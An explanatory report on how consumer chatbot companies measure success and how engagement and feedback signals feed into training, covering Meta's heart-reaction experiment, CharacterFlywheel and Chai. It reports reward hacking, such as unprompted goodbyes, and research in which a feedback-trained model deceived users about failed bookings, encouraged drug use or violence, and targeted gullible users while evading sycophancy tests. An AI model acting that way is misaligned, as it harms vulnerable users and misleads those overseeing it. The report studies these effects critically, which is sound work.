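# The success metrics behind consumer chatbots, and which of them shape the models

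## The measures a chatbot company can use, and how they reach the model

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers ordinary people's messages in everyday language, on a website, in a phone app or inside another product. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Google runs Gemini, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) runs Meta AI, Microsoft runs Copilot, Anthropic runs Claude, and xAI, which is now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, runs Grok. Each chatbot uses a language model, a system that has learned how to write replies from an enormous amount of text. The model's owner can keep changing its behaviour by training it further.

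Chatbot companies need a way to judge whether a change made the product better. They can measure how many people return, how long they stay, how they rate replies, whether they finish what they came for, or whether the chatbot benefits them. A shopping site faces much the same choice, but a chatbot company can also feed the results back into training, and the model will then pick up whatever habits improve them, good or bad. One bad habit is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

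In August 2025 OpenAI said that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent. To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know which measures the company collects and how it uses each one.

### What each measure captures and leaves out

Daily, weekly and monthly active users (DAU, WAU and MAU) are the numbers of different people who use a product in a day, a week or a month. Someone who opens a chatbot every Sunday counts toward every weekly and monthly figure but only one daily figure in seven, so a product with many occasional users looks much bigger by the month than by the day. A person usually needs to ask only one question to count as active, and they count the same whether they leave pleased or annoyed.

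Retention is the share of a group of users who are still using the product after a set period, such as the fraction of people who signed up in March who are still using it in June. It can reveal departures that the number of active users hides. If advertising brings in new users faster than old ones leave, the number of active users rises while retention falls. Retention shows little about why people return to a chatbot. They do so because it helps them, but also out of habit or loneliness, or because their employer pays for it.

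Time spent is the number of minutes or seconds of use, per session, per user or in total. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a twenty-minute session may be an absorbing lesson in organic chemistry or someone rewording the same request for the fifth time. Time spent also falls when a chatbot answers correctly at the first attempt, because the user doesn't have to ask again.

Message counts have the same problem. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and use ChatGPT for roughly twice as many kinds of task, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*, a Norwegian news item. That may well reflect growing usefulness, but if the average covers only people who stayed for six months, part of the rise could come from light users dropping out, without anyone changing their habits.

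Explicit feedback is the ratings users give on purpose, such as thumbs up, thumbs down, emoji reactions or picking the better of two replies. It comes closer to a judgement of quality than any count of visits. But most people never rate, and those who do may not resemble the rest. They also rate on the spot, when a person asking about a rash, for example, can usually tell whether the answer was clear and kind but not whether it was right. This gives sycophantic replies an advantage.

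Task completion measures whether the user got done what they came to do. It is an excellent measure for code that either runs or doesn't. For other tasks, the company has to guess the task from the conversation and then guess the outcome from what the user did next. A user who stops typing may have finished or may have given up. Some conversations have no task, such as when a person chats for companionship.

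Wellbeing measures are meant to capture how chatbot use affects people, such as through loneliness, dependence or later regret. They come closest to what most people would want a company to care about, but they are slow and expensive to collect because someone has to ask users, ideally more than once over several months. OpenAI calls its aim of use that helps people "healthy engagement", but the term has no agreed formula.

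### The four roles a metric can play

A company can publish a number as a headline figure, set it as a target for staff, use it as a launch test to choose which version of the product ships, or use it as a training signal for the model. One number may play several of these roles. For instance, a billion weekly users was a target for OpenAI well before it was a headline figure. The company meant to reach it by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

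The roles differ in how directly they affect the model. A headline figure influences investors and journalists. A target guides employees, who may meet it without changing the model, for example by offering a cheaper subscription or a new phone app. The company uses a launch test to choose among models its engineers have already built. A training signal changes the model itself.

#### Launch tests

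The usual launch test is an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two or more versions and compares what they do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an example from Microsoft. The team behind the company's property site tried six designs of a "Find a home" box, kept each visitor on the same design throughout, and compared average revenue per user. The best design raised that average by almost 10%.

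Before such a test, a team has to choose the metric it will use to judge the result. Kohavi and colleagues call this the overall evaluation criterion. The choice matters because staff are poor at predicting what will work, so the team relies on the criterion to decide. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

#### Training signals

Companies train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict what comes next in bulk text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular way of behaving. In the second stage, called post-training, the company shapes the model's behaviour with examples and rewards. Engineers show it good replies to imitate. Then, in the method that made chatbots popular, they collect people's choices between pairs of replies to the same message and train a second model, called a reward model,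 to predict those choices. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, in a cycle that repeats many thousands of times.

Nothing in this procedure requires the score to stand for quality. Engineers can train a reward model to predict any rating or user action that the company records, such as a thumbs up, a longer conversation or a visit the next day. They can also combine several scores into one weighted reward:

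R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Here r₁ might be a score for accuracy, r₂ for safety and r₃ for the predicted chance of a thumbs up, and the weights w set how much each counts. Companies seldom publish the weights. Even a published weight could mislead, because a term's influence also depends on how much its score varies between replies. If every candidate reply is about equally accurate, a heavy weight on accuracy hardly affects which reply scores highest overall.

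A launch test can also act as a training signal. Suppose a team builds twenty candidate models, ships the one whose users stay longest, and starts the next round from that model. After several rounds, the model will probably have drifted towards longer conversations, even though no reward included time spent. The company could still truthfully say that it does not train on time spent.

### Goodhart's law

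All of these measures are proxies for something harder to observe. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, noted that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Part of the reason is that picking the top scorer out of many candidates selects partly for benefit and partly for the flaws of the measure. Suppose a version's score is the sum of its true benefit and an error, and that across versions the two are unrelated and spread in the same way. Then a version that scores ten points above average has, on average, five points of extra benefit and five points of error.

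Training makes this problem worse than choosing among existing versions does, because it keeps producing new behaviour that scores well. If the metric is time spent, the easiest way to lengthen conversations may at first be to make them more useful, so minutes and benefit rise together. Once the easy improvements run out, the model can still gain minutes by padding its answers, ending every reply with a teasing question, praising the user, or holding back part of an answer. These tactics don't help users, and may harm them. A correlation between minutes and benefit observed before the company began optimizing for minutes is therefore weak evidence of how the two will relate after a year of optimization.

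### An invented example with three versions

The following numbers are made up. A company gives each of three versions of its chatbot to 1,000 randomly chosen people for 7 days.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily users | 400 | 440 | 440 |
| Minutes per daily user | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Total minutes over the week | 16,800 | 33,880 | 12,320 |

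B and C each have 10% more daily users than A, so that measure doesn't distinguish between them. Users spend by far the most time with B, followed by A and then C. The order is reversed for task completion, with C first and B last. The company would ship B or C depending on which measure it used.

If each daily user brings one task a day, combining the table's rows gives 320 completed tasks a day for A, 308 for B and 374 for C. Version B attracts more people than A, but they complete fewer tasks in total. The most likely explanation is that B's users spend their extra five minutes struggling, but the table can't confirm it. If many of them came for conversation, task completion is the wrong measure, and only a wellbeing measure would show whether the eleven minutes did them any good.

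The average number of daily users also doesn't show whether the same people return each day. An average of 440 over a week could mean the same 440 people came every day, or that 1,000 people came about three days each. The weekly count would be 440 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

A company might combine the two measures that disagree into one score. Let the score be the percentage change in minutes per daily user compared with A, times a weight w, plus the percentage change in the completion rate, times 1 − w. B's minutes are up 83% and its completion rate is down 12.5%. C's minutes are down 33% and its completion rate is up about 6%. C wins with a 10% weight on minutes, and B wins with 20%. The switch comes at about 14%, a low figure because minutes change far more than the completion rate does. B would therefore still win with 85% of the weight on the completion rate, even though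 it has the lowest completion rate of the three.

Chance also complicates the comparison. On a single day, the gap between 400 and 440 users out of 1,000 is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the 1.96 needed for the usual 95% confidence level. A full week of data helps, but less than one might hope, because many of the same people return each day. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can run far larger tests, which removes most of the noise but not the disagreement between the rows.

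### The fault that made Bing look better

Web search companies faced this problem long before chatbots. During an A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked relatively good next to such bad results.

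Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, raising the engine's share of all searches and its revenue per search, and many project teams had incentives to pursue them. By measures like these, the bug was a great success. The paper argues that if short-term gains on those goals were a sound test for launching a change, Bing should "intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue". It compares the effect to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money for a while, then loses its customers to a competitor.

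Their remedy was to take the target apart. The number of distinct queries in a month is a product of three terms:

queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people get each version. Queries per session should fall if people find their answers faster, but it also falls when they give up, so the paper recommends minimising it only if users complete their tasks. The paper recommends increasing sessions per user, because satisfied users should come back more often, and this measure became a key component of Bing's criterion. The paper also warns that long sessions may be a sign of frustration.

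The remedy assumes that people return because their last visit went well. That is fairly safe for a search engine, because a rival is one click away and few people become attached to a results page. A chatbot remembers its users, flatters some of them and keeps others company, so a return visit is weaker evidence of a good experience. Sessions per user also fails to separate versions B and C in the invented example. If every daily user has one session a day, the two tie again, at just over three sessions per person for the week. The paper's other condition, that people complete their tasks, would separate them, but task completion is the part a chatbot company finds hardest to measure.

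### The figures companies publish

Chatbot companies mostly publish counts of active users, and each company chooses its own unit. OpenAI counts by the week and reported 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer event on 29 September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news-agency report. OpenAI's Adam Fry gave the same number to Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology. Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) quotes Fry as saying that the number grew "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months".

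OpenAI's July announcement of "more than one billion active users" didn't specify a time period. The figure covered all of the company's products, including the programming tool Codex, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explained. The September figure may also include more than ChatGPT, since OpenAI described it as "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

Google reports the Gemini app's audience in monthly users. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that the app had reached one billion users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) repeated the figure without saying what period it covered, but *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the slides accompanying the results specified monthly active users. Alphabet gave no daily total. In July it had disclosed only that daily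 users had tripled in a year, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

*ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, published by The News in Data in October 2026, noted that Meta's most recent total for Meta AI, one billion monthly users, dates from May 2025. Later in October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in August. Counting accounts gives a higher total than counting active users, since a person who tries Muse once and never returns still has an account. Meta does report daily users for its established apps, an average of 3.64 billion, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

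In the papers it filed before selling shares to the public, SpaceX gave the newest total for Grok. It counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features on 31 March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. That is about 21% of the roughly 550 million users of X, Musk's social network, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*. SpaceX did not explain how it counts use of Grok inside X, where people can come across it without opening a chatbot. Grok Bot, a separate product, has 800,000 paid weekly users, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026).

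Anthropic publishes no user count for Claude, but outside firms estimate it. Sensor Tower estimated about 245 million monthly users in May 2026, and Similarweb estimated 157 million for the mobile app alone in August. Such estimates can differ widely from a company's own count. The News in Data compared Sensor Tower's May figure for Gemini, 662 million, with the 900 million that Google announced the same month.

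The table gives the latest total found for each product, which is weekly for ChatGPT and monthly for Gemini. Everyone who is active in a given week is also active in that month, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is probably wider than the difference between the two totals.

| Product | Latest published figure | Unit | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | September 2026, repeated in November | ПРАЙМ, Schwartz |
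| Gemini | More than 1 billion | Monthly users of the app | October 2026 | Rijo |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly users | May 2025 | The News in Data |
| Grok | About 117 million | Monthly users of Grok features | March 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Claude | None | None | None | The News in Data |

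## Meta AI: training a chatbot to earn heart reactions

Meta has reported a billion monthly users for Meta AI, but this headline figure doesn't show how the company trains the model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a research paper from Meta, describes how researchers trained versions of Meta AI to earn more heart emojis and then tested them on real users. It is the clearest public record of explicit feedback used as a training signal, because it covers why the researchers chose the signal, how much weight they gave it and what happened as a result.

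Reward models usually learn from paid annotators, who compare replies according to written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, so they looked for a signal from the users themselves.

### From retention to hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers compared hearts with thumbs up and thumbs down. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention. A new user counted as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day.

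The team used logistic regression, a method that relates a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, and adjusted for things like how many prompts each person sent on the first day. The results are in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These effects are modest, since 8% higher odds would turn a 50% chance of staying into about 52%.

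Hearts therefore had the strongest link with retention, though it was only slightly stronger than the link for thumbs down. Someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so the link doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay. Adjusting for the number of prompts only partly corrects for this.

Han and colleagues note that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. When a user returns in the second week, it is hard to know which reply brought them back, whereas a heart is attached to a specific reply. The researchers therefore used retention to help choose which reaction to train on, but did not include it in the reward. They trained a reward model on that reaction and used the model's scores to train the chatbot.

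### Predicting a heart

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. The researchers assembled one million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. Collecting that many hearts at the usual rate would take about 100 million messages. Each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Nearly all good replies get no heart, so a 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the reply.

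From these examples the reward model learned to estimate a probability:

P[Love] = Pr(heart | conversation, reply)

The researchers built the scoring model from a small version of Llama 3, one of Meta's language models. It scored 0.85 on a standard test of ranking, using 5,000 later conversations. This means that, given one reply with a heart and one without, it rated the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

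Annotators compare two replies to the same message, so any difference in their ratings must come from the replies. Hearts come from separate conversations, and a user may send one because of an earlier reply or a good mood. To test how much the lack of pairs matters, the researchers took a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only 3%. This suggests that a reward model can learn from unpaired replies, but the labels in that dataset weren't hearts, so the experiment doesn't show that hearts track quality.

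Other checks suggest that heart reactions mostly track tone. The replies that scored highest were often warm, emotional farewells, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers used a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

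Even so, the reward model predicted hearts very well. The team took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, and averaged each version's scores on the same 10,000 prompts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions in Meta's live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still strong. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could also use the score before launch to block any model likely to earn fewer hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

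### The live test

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. In each training step, the chatbot learned from whichever of four replies a reward model scored highest. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than three scores for the same reply.

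Meta randomly assigned each user to one of the versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts per version. The researchers measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | None | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
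| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, even a 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to about 19%, and for the aggressive version's from 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. After a correction for this, the aggressive version's gain would almost certainly remain statistically significant, but the moderate version's might not.

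Among the ten most common uses, heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, or 0.25 points. The score has no natural zero, so this doesn't mean 16% fewer useful answers. In the kind of reward model Meta used for helpfulness, a 0.25-point gap would normally mean annotators prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favorable to the aggressive version.

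The strangest change was that the chatbot began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It learned this because users often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. In one example a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

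The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with people returning, but the resulting chatbot tried to end conversations. People usually expect engagement training to produce a chatbot that keeps them talking.

### What the test proves and what it leaves out

The three versions' training differed only in the weight on hearts, so the randomized test is good evidence that training for hearts made the chatbot earn more of them. There was only one model for each weight, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because the effect was larger at the larger weight. Few public studies follow a user signal from its use as a training reward to its effect on the behaviour of real users.

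Retention was part of the reason for choosing hearts, but Han and colleagues don't report results for it, leaving both retention and trust to future work. A rough calculation suggests that the hearts themselves can't have affected retention much. The 28% gain raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the original link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, that would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Training for hearts could still have affected retention in other ways, for instance if the warmer tone also pleased the vast majority who never send a heart, or if the farewells drove people away.

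They didn't measure wellbeing either, which is a serious gap because hearts rose most in the conversations where the chatbot's effect on a person probably matters most. A heart from someone who talks to Meta AI about a break-up might mean that the conversation helped them through a bad evening or that they are starting to prefer the chatbot to their friends, and the reward model would treat both hearts the same.

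The paper calls the moderate version a healthy balance but doesn't state whether Meta released it to everyone. Meta therefore used heart reactions to train models for a live experiment, but may not have used them to train the standard product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta later used engagement itself as the main measure of success in A/B tests of its character chatbots.

### Simulated users who reward harm

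Before Meta published its results, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored how badly this kind of training could go wrong. The researchers simulated thumbs ratings, a signal that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training the following year. They used language models to play the users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. In each round, a small Llama 3 model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated.

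The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted an excuse to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. It also played down the risks of harmful actions users were considering and agreed with extreme political views.

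In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for the therapy conversations, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot received a short description of each user, which portrayed the gameable ones as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the researchers removed mentions of gullibility from the descriptions.

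An average can hide behaviour of this kind. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were gameable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Meta's safety figures are also averages over a fixed set of prompts, so they couldn't rule out harm concentrated among a few susceptible users. Meta's paper contains no evidence of such targeting, but its researchers didn't report looking for it.

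Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations was more effective, but in the booking experiment the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling instead of falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

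The study's weak point is that a language model simulated its users. A model instructed to reward encouragement of drug use will do so, but the experiment can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that the number needn't be large, given their results when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behavior.

### Later evidence

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models of different sizes, with half of the simulated users gameable. Larger models were much less likely to exploit gameable users in therapy conversations, but more likely to do so in general advice and political conversations. They traced much of this reversal to the cues in each setting. Larger models became more cautious when the prompt cast them as therapists and described the user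 as vulnerable. When the only cue was a message that sounded eager for approval, larger models were better at detecting and exploiting it. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading chatbots have, so the pattern may not extend to them.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that asking the user a question raised the simulated ratings in both the therapy and the advice settings. By contrast, Meta's training on heart reactions from real users roughly halved follow-up questions. The conversations were different, but these results are a reason to doubt that simulated users can predict which habits real ones will reinforce. The same doubt applies to *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which found more harmful behaviour in models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences.

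*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports part of the concern with experiments on people. Participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to resolve the conflict. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than participants who talked to a less flattering version. Ratings and the intention to return are two signals a company might reasonably combine as a safeguard, but both favoured the version with the worse outcome.

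*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. It used a language model to flag conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they had acted on Claude's advice, often with signs of regret. Users apparently give low ratings for harm they notice, so their ratings do little to reveal false beliefs they still hold.

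That study is observational, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts written to invite risky replies, they used the model to score up to 32 candidate replies and kept the highest-scoring one. The frequency of risky replies changed little as a result.

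## Meta's character chatbots: training for engagement itself

Meta also runs chatbots that play characters. In July 2024 it launched AI Studio, a tool that lets people design their own chatbots. Instagram creators can use it to make an AI version of themselves that replies to fans. Creators choose which topics the AI avoids and whom it answers, and Meta labels the replies as AI, according to Meta (2024).

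*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, covers 15 versions, built between January 2024 and April 2025, of the model behind Meta's characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's researchers write that "our primary focus is on engagement rather than utility". They judged each version by how often and how much people used the characters, whereas in the heart-reaction experiment they had trained on a signal that they hoped was related to retention.

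### Breadth and depth

The researchers used two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user is active. If a test has D periods and n users, and the first user is active in d₁ of the periods, the second in d₂ and so on, then:

breadth = (d₁/D + d₂/D + … + dₙ/D) / n

The periods are apparently days, since an appendix refers to a user's "average daily participation". If so, breadth is the average number of daily users divided by the size of the group, a version of DAU suited to an experiment.

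Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among people who were active at all. If S₁ is the first user's total engagement over the whole test, then:

depth = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (number of users whose S is above zero)

Meta's definition doesn't specify what S counts. The appendix gives "total sends" as an example, which suggests messages sent, so depth may not measure time spent at all.

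In this invented example, four people use a character chatbot for seven days, and S is the number of messages. The only difference with the new version is that Chloe stays away.

| | Days active, old | Messages, old | Days active, new | Messages, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Ben | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Result** | **Breadth 36%** | **Depth 28** | **Breadth 32%** | **Depth 41** |

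For the old version, breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 + 0/7) / 4, or about 36%, and depth is 84 messages divided by three people, or 28. Meta reports results as lift, the percentage change from the control group to the test group. Here the lift is −10% for breadth and +46% for depth, although nobody sent more messages.

So depth can rise because light users leave. A single heavy user can also raise it. If Ana had sent 105 messages to the old version instead of 70, depth would have risen by 42%. Checking breadth as well helps detect the loss of users, which usually lowers it. But neither measure shows whether extra use is spread across many people or concentrated in a few.

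### How engagement reaches the model

Breadth and depth, like retention, are hard to trace to any one reply. They also aren't differentiable, so engineers can't calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would affect them. Meta's researchers therefore trained reward models as a proxy for engagement and saved the real measures for a final test.

Each round started with conversations from real users and internal testers. Annotators compared pairs of replies, mainly for how engaging they were. They also flagged replies that broke a character's instructions and edited some of them. The researchers trained reward models to predict the annotators' preferences.

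Next, the researchers generated several candidate replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a set threshold. They trained the chatbot, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, to imitate these replies, along with safety examples and other data. After a small round of safety and style fixes, they used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a chatbot towards high-scoring replies. This step trained only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so it never ran a conversation to its end.

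Finally, Meta typically gave the new version to 10% of users and the current version to another 10%, and compared breadth and depth over seven days. Conversations with users then supplied data for the next round.

Breadth and depth served as the launch test, while annotators' preferences were the main training signal. The model never received a reward for an actual return visit, but engagement still shaped the training procedure because the researchers used A/B tests to decide how to train. For example, switching to a different reinforcement learning method raised breadth by 1.52%. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

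The reward models were a rough substitute and quickly went out of date. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 54.6% of pairs from a late-December batch of live chats, where guessing would give 50%. Once the researchers added that batch to the training data, agreement rose to 66.9%. The task is difficult partly because annotators often disagree about what is engaging. In a separate experiment, the reward models did much better on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

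### Predicting whether the user continues

Meta's researchers also trained models to predict two user actions, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs up. In a small study, the predictions largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. The researchers still chose not to use the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could exploit their biases.

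Researchers found that users often skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings therefore favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thank-yous and good-nights are common. Similar problems appeared in the heart-reaction experiment, where the chatbot asked fewer questions and kept saying goodbye.

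The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the labels well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the reply.

The researchers used both predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate. A high predicted chance that the user would continue could therefore help a reply become a training example, but this prediction did not count toward the reward in reinforcement learning.

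Chai Research, a smaller company whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had used the same signal more directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would keep chatting. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, measured in user messages per session, even though the chatbot itself received no further training.

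Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over 30 days, testing each on a separate group of new users. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
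|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. A company deciding what to launch by conversation length would have chosen that model, while one deciding by retention would have chosen the third. The gap in retention between the first two models is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real. These changes are relative, so a 30% gain would raise a retention rate of 10% to 13%.

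Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of Chai's ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Chai's researchers assumed that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves, but they didn't test this.

### Eight versions on live users

Meta developed the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight afterwards. The table shows how breadth and depth changed with each of those eight, compared with the previous version. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's, in real users' conversations and in internal ones.

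| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, users | Reward model, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
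| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's researchers count seven of the eight versions as improvements, which is slightly generous. V8's confidence intervals include zero for both measures, so its apparent gain in depth could be chance. Six versions improved significantly in at least one measure, and four of those six improved significantly in both.

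If all the changes had lasted and compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21% over the eight versions and depth by about 74%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a seven-day test can pick up a burst of interest that later fades. Meta's chart of total engagement also shows strong growth, but the researchers caution that model updates don't account for all of it.

Some of the gains came from new features. V9 let users ask a character for a picture, and breadth rose by 1.7% compared with text-only chat. V10 let the model send pictures without being asked. The researchers describe these pictures as the main reason for V10's gain in breadth, although V10 had other improvements too.

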